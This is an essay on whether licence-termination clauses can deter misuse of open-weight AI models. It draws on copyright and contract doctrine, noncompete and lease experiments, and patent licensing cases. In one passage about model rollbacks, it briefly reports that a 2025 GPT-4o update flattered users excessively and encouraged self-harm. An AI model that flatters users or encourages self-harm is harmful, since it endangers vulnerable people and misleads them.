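# Can licence-termination clauses deter misuse of open-weight AI models?

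## What a termination clause threatens, and when a threat deters

Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1, are AI models whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. The strongest open-weight models now compete with models that companies keep on their own servers. In July 2026 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which within a day replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

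Developers usually publish weights under a licence, which makes the developer the licensor (the party that grants permission) and anyone who downloads the weights a licensee. Many of these licences contain use restrictions, which forbid such things as harassment, malware or weapons work. Many also contain a termination clause, which ends the licensee's rights when a stated event occurs, either automatically or once the licensor gives notice. A user who breaks the rules can therefore lose the legal right to use the model. But the developer usually cannot see what people do with downloaded weights and cannot switch them off, so it is unclear whether the threat of termination changes what anyone does.

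### How a licence attaches to a download

Most people get weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Each model there normally has a model card, a page that describes it and names its licence. Some developers ask for a click before the download starts. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), a person accepts the terms by clicking "I Accept", or by using or distributing any part of the model. A click leaves a record. Acceptance by use is meant to bind people who never clicked, such as someone who got the files from a colleague, but it is legally weaker. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, where the user had no real notice of them.

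Chae and colleagues also found that 85% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had an explicit licence, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which is a list of forbidden uses. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which programmers wrote for ordinary software and which allow use for any purpose, covered 61.4% of the models. Those models generally have no forbidden uses for a termination clause to punish. Use restrictions appear mostly in custom licences like Llama's and in Responsible AI Licences (RAILs), which permit use subject to listed restrictions and require each user to pass those restrictions on.

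A software licence is normally enforceable through copyright, because the user needs permission to copy the software and the licence grants it. It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. If it does not, the developer can rely only on a contract. The Austrian law firm Schoenherr explains in *Licences for local AI models* (2025) that the developer would then have to prove that a contract exists, which the user would have every reason to deny, and that the terms would hardly bind a third party who got the weights through an unofficial channel.

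### Conditions and covenants

Even where copyright does apply, the licensor's remedies depend largely on whether the user broke a condition or a covenant. A condition limits the permission itself, so a user who breaks it is acting without permission and may be infringing copyright. A covenant is a separate promise, and breaking it leaves the permission in place and gives the licensor only a claim for breach of contract. The digital-rights group EFF says licensors care about the difference because copyright damages are often larger, the standards for an injunction differ, and the winner of a copyright case can seek attorneys' fees, whereas each side in a contract case generally pays its own.

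In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, applied the distinction to a free download. Robert Jacobsen managed a project that gave away software for programming model trains. He accused a commercial competitor of copying the project's files without the authors' names, the copyright notices and the description of changes that the licence required. The trial court treated those requirements as covenants and refused Jacobsen a preliminary injunction. The Federal Circuit vacated that ruling. The licence granted its rights "provided that" the user met the requirements, and under California law that phrase typically denotes a condition. The court also recognised that a programmer who charges nothing can still have an economic interest to protect.

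A later case makes it doubtful that a condition such as "provided that the user does not harass anyone" would turn harassment into copyright infringement. Blizzard, the company behind the online game World of Warcraft, prohibited bots that play the game for their owners, and it demanded that the maker of one stop selling it. The maker sued for a declaration that the sales did not infringe Blizzard's copyrights, and Blizzard counterclaimed. The law firm Proskauer describes the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions versus Contract Covenants* (2011). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, held that breaking a licence term can be infringement only if the act also involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or altering the work. Using a bot neither copied nor altered the game. The judges worried that otherwise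 a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into copyright infringement by making the licence conditional on avoiding it.

A ban on harassment looks much more like the ban on bots than like Jacobsen's attribution rules, because it concerns what a person does with a running program, while Jacobsen's competitor had allegedly modified and distributed the files themselves. On that reasoning, most use restrictions on AI models would support only a contract claim, which may be worth little when the model is free. Contract damages generally compensate the licensor for a loss, and a developer who gave the weights away will struggle to show what it lost when a stranger used them to write abusive messages.

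Once termination ends the user's permission, the licensor can argue that any further copying or distribution infringes copyright, whatever the user is doing with the model. A breach of contract can therefore become a copyright case, provided copyright protects the weights.

### What the user loses

A company that hosts a model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts, because customers reach the model through the company's own servers. Once an account is closed, the customer can no longer run the model through it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights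 people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the files, but there is no reliable way to keep people from using or sharing copies they have already downloaded.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, removing a model from the hosting site Hugging Face or the code-sharing site GitHub is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Removal does little against someone who saved a copy or can find one elsewhere.

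A licensee whose rights have ended still has a model that works exactly as it did before. The Llama 4 licence obliges them to delete the files and stop using them, but Meta has no general way of checking. The loss is legal, so its severity depends on how exposed the user is to legal action. A company that has built a product on the model may face a claim each time it ships a copy. Its customers may want assurances that it holds the necessary rights, and lawyers for anyone buying the company will probably ask too. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's alert for businesses, advises companies to review the licence before deploying a model, trace the licensing history of versions modified by others, and plan for changes in the terms. Someone running the same files under a false name on a rented machine has no customers asking about their rights to the model.

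### Two kinds of trigger

Termination clauses also differ in what triggers them. Use-triggered termination applies when someone uses the model in a forbidden way, such as to generate malware. Suit-triggered termination applies when the licensee brings a lawsuit or other formal challenge over intellectual property. The licensor normally hears of such a challenge but may never learn of a forbidden use.

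The Llama 4 licence provides for both discretionary and automatic termination. If a licensee breaches any term, including the acceptable use policy, Meta may terminate the licence, so it has to discover the breach and decide to act. If a licensee starts proceedings alleging that Llama 4 or its outputs infringe the licensee's own rights, the licence ends automatically as of the date of filing. Meta had used the same wording for Llama 3.2. The clause covers suits against "any entity" as well as suits against Meta. Meta would not be a party to a case against another company that uses Llama, and might have to learn of the claim from court records or the press, but that is still much easier than finding out what someone does with the model on their own computer.

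### A condition for deterrence

A rough formula helps to keep these differences apart. The threat deters a user when

p × e × w × L > b

Here p is the chance that the licensor learns of the breach, e is the chance that it then acts, and w is the chance that a court upholds the claim. L is the loss that the licensor can actually collect or impose, and b is what the user gains from the breach. The left-hand side is the user's expected loss. Because the terms are multiplied, one very small value can make the whole product small, even if the others are large. The formula leaves out conscience, reputation and risk aversion, all of which would make people more cautious than it predicts.

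Users act on their beliefs about these values, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. The in terrorem effect is deterrence that comes from fear of a clause, whether or not a court would enforce it or the licensor would be able to. Lawyers borrowed the name, Latin for "in order to frighten", from clauses in wills.

Some of the best evidence on such beliefs comes from noncompetes, the clauses that bar employees from leaving for a competitor. In *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (2024), Prescott and Starr found that employees tend to think even clearly unenforceable noncompetes are enforceable, and that this mistake likely causes them to pass up better jobs. In the formula, the true w is close to zero, but the employee behaves as though it were high. Wilf-Townsend surveys this research in *Deterring Unenforceable Terms* (2025) and concludes that employees' beliefs about the law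 affect their behaviour more than the law itself does.

It is not clear how far this applies to AI models. An employee with a noncompete signed a contract with a company that knows their name and will notice when they leave. A person who downloads weights may never have opened the licence, and a clause can't deter someone who doesn't know about it. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, measured how quickly notice of these restrictions disappears. It tracked the versions that other people derived from visibly restricted models by further training, merging or compression. The share still showing a restriction halved every 1.31 steps of derivation, a rate that would leave only about a fifth showing one after three steps. The original restriction may still apply in law to a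 model that no longer shows it, but the model's users have little reason to suspect this.

### Two invented cases

Suppose a large firm has built a product on a restricted model and could save $200,000 by ignoring one of the restrictions, while an anonymous operator expects to make $20,000 by selling harassing images made with the same model. The figures in this example are invented.

| | p | e | w | L | Expected loss | Gain (b) | Expected loss if p = 1 |
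|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | $50 million | $3 million | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Anonymous operator | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.4 | $10,000 | $8 | $20,000 | $400 |

The firm's expected loss is fifteen times its gain, so it should comply. The operator's expected loss is $8, against a gain of $20,000. The operator presumably also risks prosecution in many countries, and the deterrent the licence adds to that is negligible.

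The contrast is due more to L than to detection, although the firm is fifteen times as likely to get caught. If the firm had the operator's p of 0.02, its expected loss would still be $200,000, exactly what it would gain. For the threat to deter, the product of the three probabilities has to exceed b divided by L. That threshold is 0.004 for the firm and 2 for the operator, and no product of probabilities can be greater than 1. As long as the licensor can collect only half of what the operator earns, even perfect detection and a certain win in court would not deter the operator.

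The firm's case also shows how a clause that no court would uphold can deter someone who knows it is unenforceable. The formula counts L only if the licensor wins, but a defendant has to pay lawyers either way. In *The Puzzling Persistence of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, Sullivan asks why sophisticated drafters keep clauses they know to be invalid, and suggests that the other party either does not realise the clause is invalid or will not risk the cost of proving it. If the firm's w is zero and a defence costs $2 million, then with p and e unchanged the expected bill is $300,000, which is more than the firm stands to gain. This assumes that the licensor would be as ready to sue on a hopeless claim as on a decent one, which is doubtful, but a firm that has received a stern letter may not want to test whether the licensor will sue.

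The term b should measure what the user gains over the next best option, which for many purposes is another model under a permissive licence. A user who fears losing Llama can switch to one of those and do the same thing without breaching any licence, so the clause can prevent a breach without preventing the misuse.

### What a visible trigger changes

The last column of the table sets p to 1, as if the licensor learned of every breach. The firm's expected loss rises from $3 million to $10 million. The operator's rises from $8 to $400, which is still a small fraction of $20,000.

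Suit-triggered termination comes close to this situation, because a licensee that sues the licensor discloses its name, its address and the date of the suit. The gain in the formula is then the value of the lawsuit. With e and w as before, the large firm would drop a patent claim worth $2 million to keep its licence, but would press one worth $30 million. The operator has no patents to assert and does not want to appear in court, so it never triggers the clause.

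A clause that ends a company's licence for filing an infringement claim has little to do with misuse. The company would lose its licence by suing even if it had followed every use restriction, and generating malware every day would not trigger the clause.

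## Contract clauses that deter without being enforced

### Wills that punish a challenge

A no-contest clause in a will cancels a beneficiary's gift if the beneficiary challenges the will in court and loses. The in terrorem effect takes its name from these clauses. If such a clause deters the beneficiary from going to court, it is never enforced.

Suppose a will leaves an heir $200,000. She thinks the will is invalid and that an earlier one, which gave her $600,000 instead, should stand. She has a 20% chance of proving it, and the case would cost her $50,000. If the will contains no such clause, she keeps the $200,000 even if she loses, so on average suing leaves her with

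0.2 × $600,000 + 0.8 × $200,000 − $50,000 = $230,000

which is $30,000 more than she would have by doing nothing. With the clause, losing costs her the gift as well, and suing leaves her with

0.2 × $600,000 − $50,000 = $70,000

against a certain $200,000. Without the clause it pays her to sue if her chance of winning is above 12.5%. With it, the chance has to be above about 42%.

The clause deters her only because the will leaves her something. If she stood to inherit nothing, the clause would make no difference, and suing would pay if her chance of winning were above about 8%. A gift of $10,000 would raise that threshold only to 10%. Estate lawyers therefore advise clients to leave a likely challenger enough that they won't want to risk losing it.

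Someone who forged a will, or bullied a dying person into signing one, could use a no-contest clause to deter challenges to it. Most US states enforce these clauses, but many excuse a challenger who had probable cause. The *Restatement (Third) of Property*, an influential summary of American law, defines probable cause as evidence that would lead a reasonable and properly advised person to see a substantial likelihood of success. A Florida statute goes further and makes no-contest clauses in wills unenforceable whatever the challenger's reasons.

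The probable-cause exception weakens the deterrent less than one might expect. Let q be the chance that, if the heir loses her case, she still keeps her gift because the judge accepts that she had probable cause. Suing is then worth $70,000 + $160,000 × q, which exceeds the $200,000 she keeps by not suing only if q is above 81%. An heir with a one-in-five chance of winning is unlikely to be that sure that a judge will consider her chances substantial. The same calculation applies to an heir in Florida who has read the will but doesn't know that the state's statute makes the clause void. She won't sue unless she is more than 81% sure that the clause is void.

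### When a threat counts as a penalty

Contract law restricts terms that work by fear. The usual explanation is that contract remedies exist to compensate the injured party, and that private parties should not punish each other. In England the main restriction is the rule against penalties, which makes certain clauses triggered by a breach of contract unenforceable.

The classic statement of the rule on penalties comes from *Dunlop v New Garage* (1915). Dunlop supplied tyres to a dealer that promised not to sell them below list price and to pay £5 for every tyre it sold in breach. Lord Dunedin distinguished a penalty, which is meant to frighten a party out of breaching (*in terrorem*), from a genuine advance estimate of the loss. A sum was a penalty if it was extravagant compared with the greatest loss that could follow from the breach. The House of Lords upheld the £5 because undercutting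 would damage Dunlop's whole system of prices and nobody could estimate that damage in advance.

A century later, in *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court restated the rule in a way that allows much more room for deterrence. Talal El Makdessi had sold control of an advertising group and promised not to compete with it. If he broke that promise, he would lose the remaining instalments of the price, and the buyer could make him sell his other shares cheaply. He broke it, and the court upheld both consequences. A clause is now a penalty only if it imposes a detriment out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in performance. That interest can go beyond compensation. In a companion case, the court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park. The operator lost nothing when a driver overstayed, but it had a legitimate interest in freeing spaces for other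 drivers.

The rule against penalties probably does not cover the loss of a licence in most cases. It governs only what happens on a breach, and a licensee who sues the licensor has usually not committed one, because a clause like Llama's ends the licence when a suit begins but does not forbid the suit. Termination for a forbidden use does follow a breach, but the justices in *Cavendish* gave different reasons on whether the rule applies to taking away a benefit, as opposed to demanding a payment. Even if it does, the licensee would have to show that losing a free licence is out of all proportion to the developer's interest in preventing the use of its model for, say, malware. A company that lost the basis of its business over a missing attribution notice would have a better argument.

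English courts can also relieve a party from forfeiting property, for example when a tenant is late with the rent. But in *Sport International Bussum v Inter-Footwear* (1984), the House of Lords declined to extend that relief to a trade mark licence.

A model licence that charged a fixed sum for each forbidden use would be directly subject to the penalty rule. After the car park case, an English court might uphold a moderate sum. American courts apply a test closer to Lord Dunedin's. They generally require that the damages were hard to predict and that the sum was a reasonable estimate of them (Newman and Sawicki, *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, 2026). A large sum for misusing a free model would probably fail that test.

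### Noncompetes in states that refuse to enforce them

Noncompete clauses are close to a natural test of whether a clause can deter when courts won't enforce it. California has treated them as void since 1872, but employers there still put them in contracts and handbooks.

*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) uses a 2014 survey of about 11,500 people in the US labour force. Workers with noncompetes changed jobs less often, and those who moved were more likely to join an employer that did not compete with their old one. Both patterns held whether or not the state enforced noncompetes.

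*Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2018), an earlier draft, gives more detail on the same survey. More than 40% of the employees surveyed said that a noncompete had been a factor in turning down a competitor's offer. The figure was 40% even among those without a bachelor's degree, few of whom are likely to know any trade secrets. Employees who believed that their firm would sue and that a court would enforce the clause were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to turn down an offer because of it. Much of that association disappeared once the analysis accounted for whether the employer had reminded them of the clause, and a reminder was associated with a 39-point increase. How strictly the state enforced noncompetes did not predict whether workers saw theirs as a barrier.

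These figures probably reflect more than the effect of the clause. Firms that use noncompetes differ from firms that don't, people who plan to stay may mind signing less, and employers may remind only the people they expect to leave. Of those who had signed a noncompete, 67.4% said that none had ever affected a decision about changing jobs, so the clause seems to matter a great deal to a minority.

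Prescott and Starr studied what employees believe about noncompetes. According to a review of their paper on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, about 70% of employees in states that do not enforce noncompetes thought the clauses were enforceable, compared with about 75% in states that do enforce them. Employees' beliefs therefore had little to do with the law in their state. Prescott and Starr then ran an experiment in which they told employees whether their own noncompete was enforceable. The information changed what the employees believed and what they said they would do, but an unenforceable noncompete was still a factor in whether they would take a new job. This may be partly because they feared legal bills and partly because they were reluctant to break a promise. The experiment measured stated intentions, and people may act differently when they have a real offer.

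*Clause and Effect* (Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, 2026) reports a later field experiment that observed what workers did. The researchers worked with an investment firm to send nearly 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters, and randomly assigned each offer one of three contracts. The first had no noncompete. The second had a six-month noncompete on page seven, where such clauses usually appear. For the third, the firm announced the clause in the first email, put it on page one and required a separate signature. The job was to review eight CVs for up to an hour's pay. About four weeks after the work ended, a competing firm offered a similar job to the recruiters who had done it. About four weeks after that, the first firm reminded them all of their obligations.

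Before the reminder, the noncompete had no detectable effect on who worked for the competitor, even among people who had signed it on page one. After the reminder, an offer with the conspicuous clause led to 36% fewer moves to the competitor than an offer without one, and an offer with the buried clause led to 52% fewer. The absolute falls were small, at 1.8 and 2.6 percentage points from a base of about 5%, because most people who got an offer never took the first job. Among those who had signed, the effect was large. Cowgill and colleagues also varied the competitor's pay at random, which let them estimate how much extra pay would offset the clause. For the buried clause, it was about $50 an hour, more than the average wage the competitor was offering.

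The first firm had agreed in advance never to enforce the clause, so e in the deterrence formula was zero, and so was the expected loss. Yet the recruiters behaved as if the expected loss were substantial. Whether a recruiter's home state enforced noncompetes made no meaningful difference. Many recruiters did not know about the clause until they received the reminder. Although they work in hiring, half of those who opened the contract with the buried clause spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page.

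The recruiters all worked in one industry on very short contracts. None of them saw a colleague taken to court, which might have frightened them more. The competitor also approached them, so they did not have to look for the job. Still, the experiment used random assignment, so most of the doubts about the survey do not apply to it. Like the survey, it found that the reminder was important.

A contract clause seems to deter more when courts will enforce it, though unenforceable clauses also deter a good deal. Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2023), in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, found that stricter enforceability of noncompetes lowers workers' earnings and reduces their movement between jobs, with larger effects among the workers most likely to sign them.

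### Void terms in leases

Leases are different because the tenant is the one with a claim, and the void clause discourages them from making it. The legal scholar Meirav Furth-Matzkin found that 73% of a sample of 70 Massachusetts leases contained at least one unenforceable clause. She then tested how such clauses affect tenants.

*The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (Furth-Matzkin, 2019) reports three experiments. In the first, 397 Massachusetts residents recruited online were asked to read and sign a lease for an imagined flat in Boston. The leases differed in only one clause. In a third of them, the landlord accepted liability for negligence, as the law requires. In another third, the landlord disclaimed it, which Massachusetts law makes void. The rest did not mention liability. The participants then learned that the roof had leaked two months after they complained about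 it, damaging their television, which would cost $200 to repair. They wrote down what they would do, and coders who did not know the study's purpose classified the answers.

Of the participants who read the void disclaimer, 23% said they would pay for the damage without contacting the landlord, compared with 16% of those whose lease had no clause on liability and 2% of those whose lease stated the law correctly. The void disclaimer thus added 7 points compared with no clause, and 11 points among participants who were renting at the time. Much of the gap between 2% and 23% comes from the accurate clause, which lowered the share by 14 points compared with no clause.

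The second experiment was smaller. It offered 105 people a $2 bonus for correctly answering whether the landlord had to pay, and let them look anything up. Only 32% of those with the void clause got it right, compared with 72% of those with no clause. The void clause also reduced the share of people who searched the web from 91% to 57%, and nearly half of those who searched after reading it still got the answer wrong.

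In the third experiment, with 405 people, Furth-Matzkin told half the participants plainly that landlords cannot disclaim this liability. Among those whose lease had the void clause, this lowered the share who would pay for the damage themselves from 22% to 5% and raised the share who thought they would probably win in court from 25% to 74%. Correct information worked much better than it did in the noncompete experiment, possibly because a tenant who asks for $200 risks little by being wrong, while an employee who changes jobs may risk a lawsuit and the loss of a salary. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

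The leaks and televisions were imagined, and real tenants may worry about annoying a landlord or may take more trouble to find out their rights. The larger problem with applying the results to software is that the participants had to read the lease. Furth-Matzkin answers that tenants look at their contract when something goes wrong. In an earlier survey, 51% of Massachusetts tenants who had had a problem with their rental said they looked at the lease because of it. But a person generating images on their own computer may never have a problem that makes them read the licence.

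### Unenforceable terms in AI contracts

Companies that sell generative AI also use terms that courts may not uphold. Newman and Sawicki hand-coded the online terms of 86 generative AI tools, collected in the first half of 2025. Nearly 85% of the tools had terms meant to rule out negligence claims, and some had terms meant to rule out all legal liability, which may or may not hold up in court. Almost 84% capped the damages a user could recover, in one case at $50. Nineteen tools required disputes to go to a forum outside the United States, which American courts would probably not enforce. The terms of Janitor AI, a chatbot service, send disputes to the courts of a nonexistent "Netherlands County" in California.

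Newman and Sawicki argue that legislators should void the most one-sided terms, but that this alone would not be enough. Their main evidence is that California employers kept using noncompetes, and workers kept obeying them, long after the law had made them void. A company loses very little by including a void term, since at worst a court ignores it, and meanwhile it may deter some people from suing. Newman and Sawicki therefore propose penalizing companies that keep using such terms with fines, a presumption of liability, or both, especially where a contract contains several of them. Some states already impose a financial penalty for each worker given a void noncompete.

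The study counts clauses and does not measure their effect on users, so extending the evidence from noncompetes to chatbot terms is an inference. The inference is weakest on awareness, because an employer can bring up a noncompete at an exit interview, whereas Newman and Sawicki cite research in which only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to a site's terms. A user with a grievance might well look up the terms, as tenants do, and a sentence denying all liability could then have the same effect as the void disclaimer in the lease experiments.

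The proposal to penalise void terms would have mostly marginal effects on open-weight licences. The 86 tools are largely online services, and none of the sixteen kinds of dispute term that Newman and Sawicki coded is a termination clause. A ban on making malware takes no legal claim away from the user, so it is not the sort of term they want to penalise. A clause that ends the licence if the licensee sues is closer, since it penalises going to court. But the proposed penalty requires a term to be clearly void, and doubts about model licences, such as whether copyright covers weights, are unresolved, so a developer could truthfully say that it believed its clause was valid.

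### Who gives in to these threats

The heir, the employee and the tenant are all known to the other party, and none of them can do what the clause discourages without being noticed. An heir who contests a will has to name the executor, a recruiter who changes firms often lists the new job on a public profile, and a tenant who wants the landlord to pay has to ask. Each has an inheritance, a career or a home that the other party could take away or make expensive to keep. A company that ships a product built on a named model is in much the same position, and company lawyers' caution about model licences probably comes partly from fear of similar losses.

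Hidden breaches are harder to study, but the recruiter experiment included one. Every contract, with or without a noncompete, forbade the recruiters to share the first firm's confidential material, and the job from the competitor gave them an easy chance to pass on the first firm's CVs. An ordinary employer would have had trouble noticing, but the researchers could tell because they had slightly changed the text of the CVs. About 4% of the recruiters who had completed the first job shared one, and the noncompete made no detectable difference. Because every contract included the confidentiality clause, the experiment doesn't show whether the clause kept the number low or whether most recruiters would have kept the CVs confidential anyway.

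Making a clause prominent also changes who agrees to it. Recruiters who saw the noncompete at the start were 15% less likely to take the job. Those who signed it anyway were more willing to work for the competitor than those whose clause was on page seven. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that the prominent clause selected people who did not expect to be caught. Use restrictions in large type above a model's download button would probably put off some cautious companies with lawful plans. Someone who wants the weights for harassment and chooses to run them at home because nobody will be watching has much less reason to hesitate.

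The firm's reminder letter is the hardest part for a model developer to reproduce. The noncompete had no measurable effect on where the recruiters worked until the firm wrote to them, which it could do because it had hired them and had their addresses. A developer can send the same kind of letter to a company that advertises which model it uses, but not to a person who got the files from a mirror site, because it has no address for them.

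## Patent licences that end when the licensee challenges the patent

A patent owner is well placed to send such a letter because it knows its licensees, who pay it royalties. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the application. A licensee in effect pays the owner for a promise not to sue. But patent offices make mistakes. They examine applications mostly without hearing from the companies that would like to see them refused, and a court may later find that a patent is invalid because the invention was not new. Anyone can then use the invention for free.

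A licensee that thinks a patent is invalid can keep paying royalties or challenge the patent in court. If the challenge ends its licence, it no longer has permission to sell its product. If the court then upholds the patent, the owner can claim damages for infringement and ask the court to stop the sales. In Capital News Service's *MedImmune Ruling Opens Gates for Patent Challenges* (2007), Harvey Kurzweil, a lawyer for the drug maker MedImmune, describes companies that took licences and paid royalties on patents they thought weak because the penalty for losing an infringement case was so severe.

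### The freedom to challenge

For much of the twentieth century, US courts could bar a licensee from arguing that a patent was invalid when the owner sued for royalties, under a doctrine called licensee estoppel. The U.S. Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in *Lear v. Adkins* (1969). John Adkins, an engineer, had found a cheap way to make gyroscopes more accurate while working for Lear, and in 1955 the company agreed to pay him royalties. Two years later, with his patent application still pending, Lear said it had found an earlier patent on the same idea and stopped paying on most of its gyroscopes. Adkins got his patent in 1960 and sued. A jury awarded him about $888,000 on those gyroscopes, and California's highest court upheld the award without letting Lear argue that the patent was invalid.

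The Supreme Court ruled that Lear could argue the patent was invalid. It reasoned that licensees are often the only people with enough money at stake to challenge a patent, and that if the law "muzzled" them, the public might keep paying for ideas that belonged to everyone. The Court also refused to enforce a term requiring Lear to pay royalties until a court held the patent invalid, because an owner who collected royalties throughout the case would have a reason to prolong it.

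*Lear* removed a legal bar to challenging patents, but most of the risk remained. Contreras (2022), in *Estoppel and No-Challenge Clauses*, a chapter of a licensing textbook, explains that a licensee who wanted to use its new freedom had to stop paying, break its contract and wait for the owner to sue. If it then lost, it was a wilful infringer, and a court could triple the damages. It would have been safer to keep paying and ask for a declaratory judgment, a ruling on the parties' rights, but in *Gen-Probe v. Vysis* (2004) the Federal Circuit held that a licensee in good standing had no live dispute with the patent owner for a court to decide.

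### What MedImmune stood to lose

MedImmune, the licensee in *MedImmune, Inc. v. Genentech, Inc.* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2007), made Synagis, a drug that helps prevent respiratory infections in infants and young children. Synagis brought in about $1 billion a year, more than 80% of MedImmune's sales revenue. In 1997 MedImmune licensed one existing patent and one pending application from Genentech, a biotechnology company. The application became a patent in December 2001, and Genentech wrote to MedImmune that the patent covered Synagis and that it expected royalties from March 2002.

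MedImmune believed that the patent was invalid and that Synagis did not infringe it. But it read the letter as a threat to end the licence and sue. If Genentech won the suit, MedImmune might have to pay triple damages and Genentech's legal fees, and a judge might order it to stop selling Synagis. MedImmune paid "under protest and with reservation of all of [its] rights", then asked a court to declare that it owed nothing.

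The lower courts followed *Gen-Probe* and dismissed those claims. The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. It accepted that Genentech would not sue while the payments continued, but held that the threat had effectively coerced MedImmune into paying. The Court compared MedImmune to someone who obeys a law they believe is unconstitutional only because they fear prosecution. That person can challenge the law without breaking it first, even though obeying it removes the danger of prosecution. The Court applied the same reasoning to a private company's threat, relying partly on a 1943 case in which licensees had kept paying royalties under an injunction. It also rejected the argument that MedImmune had settled the matter by signing the licence.

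The Court decided only that MedImmune could sue. It did not decide whether the patent was valid, or whether a licensee owes the royalties it pays during a successful challenge.

A hypothetical example shows how much the ruling could change a licensee's decision. Suppose a drug earns its maker $400 million a year in profit after a $30 million annual royalty, and the patent has ten years to run. A lawsuit takes three years and costs $10 million. A licensee that stops paying and wins saves ten years of royalties, or $300 million. If it loses, it owes triple damages of $270 million for the three unpaid years, $180 million more than the royalties would have been, and an injunction costs it seven years of profit, or $2.8 billion. A licensee that keeps paying while it sues can save the last seven years of royalties, or $210 million, assuming no refund, but it risks only the $10 million in legal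 costs.

| How the licensee challenges the patent | Net gain if it wins | Net loss if it loses | Chance of winning at which suing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops paying and waits for a suit | $290 million | $2.99 billion | 91% |
| The same, but the judge refuses an injunction | $290 million | $190 million | 40% |
| Keeps paying and sues, with the licence intact | $200 million | $10 million | 5% |
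| Sues under a licence that ends on a challenge | $290 million | $2.99 billion | 91% |

A licensee that was 80% sure the patent was invalid and expected an injunction would have kept paying under the *Gen-Probe* rule, but would sue after *MedImmune*. The 91% threshold is probably too high for most real cases. Judges don't have to triple the damages or grant an injunction, and a patent owner who won would often prefer a higher royalty to keeping a profitable drug off the market. But even the 40% threshold in the second row is eight times the one for a licensee that can sue and keep its licence.

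### Promises never to challenge

Patent owners tried to recover by contract what they had lost in *MedImmune*. The most direct way was to make the licensee promise never to challenge the patent. In *Rates Technology v. Speakeasy*, Judge Gerard Lynch (2012) wrote for a federal appeals court in New York that such a promise is void if the parties made it before any lawsuit between them.

Rates Technology owned two patents on routing telephone calls by cost. In 2007 it accused Speakeasy, a telecommunications company, of infringing them. Speakeasy paid a lump sum of $475,000 in return for a promise not to sue. It also promised not to help anyone else challenge the patents, or to challenge them itself except in its own defence. If it broke that promise, it would owe $12 million, about 25 times what it had paid.

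In 2010, when Speakeasy was about to merge with a group of companies under the name Covad, Rates Technology accused one of those companies of infringement too. That company asked a court in California to declare the patents invalid. Rates Technology then sued for the $12 million, alleging that Speakeasy and its owner, Best Buy, had passed on information that helped Covad's case.

Lynch held that *Lear* made the promise unenforceable, because otherwise any patent owner could stop its licensees from challenging a patent by describing an ordinary licence as the settlement of a dispute. Speakeasy had also signed without discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence, so it had little basis for judging how strong the patents were. The Federal Circuit had upheld a no-challenge promise in *Flex-Foot v. CRP* (2001), but the parties in that case were settling a lawsuit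 after discovery.

The promise may have had an effect even though it was void. Covad dropped its California case in December 2010, three months after Rates Technology demanded the $12 million and five months before a trial judge ruled the promise unenforceable. Lynch does not give Covad's reason, so the timing may be a coincidence.

### Ending the licence instead

A licence that ends when the licensee challenges the patent still leaves the licensee free to go to court. US courts have been more tolerant of such terms than of bans on challenges, though they have rarely had to rule on them. In *Bayer v. Housey* (2002), a federal court in Delaware considered a clause that let the licensor terminate if the licensee contested the patents, and that otherwise required the licensee to keep paying royalties during the challenge. The judge held the payment requirement unenforceable under *Lear* but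 found no fault with the right to terminate. Alfred Server and Peter Singleton, whose 2010 article Contreras reprints, call this only a tacit endorsement. They think there is credible support for enforcing termination clauses, but warn that the more a term punishes a licensee merely for bringing a challenge, the more likely a court is to reject it.

The legal distinction between a ban and a termination clause matters less in practice, as the last row of the table shows. The licensee may sue, but it faces the same losses as before *MedImmune*. Server and Singleton make the same point and report that termination clauses became more common after the ruling. They also describe milder terms, such as a royalty that rises only if the challenge fails. They consider this increase easier to defend because a patent that has survived a challenge is worth more.

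Copyright owners have more freedom than patent owners to restrict challenges by licensees. In *Saturday Evening Post v. Rumbleseat Press* (1987), Judge Richard Posner upheld an outright promise not to contest the copyright in Norman Rockwell illustrations. He reasoned that a copyright gives much less economic power than a patent because it only prevents others from copying a particular work. A court that agreed would have little reason to object to a software or model licence that merely ended if the licensee contested the copyright.

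### The European rule

EU competition law prohibits agreements that restrict competition unless their benefits justify the restriction. The European Commission issues block exemptions so that companies don't have to justify each agreement separately. The technology transfer exemption covers many licences of patents, know-how and software copyright, provided that the parties' market shares don't exceed 20% combined if they compete with each other, or 30% each if they don't.

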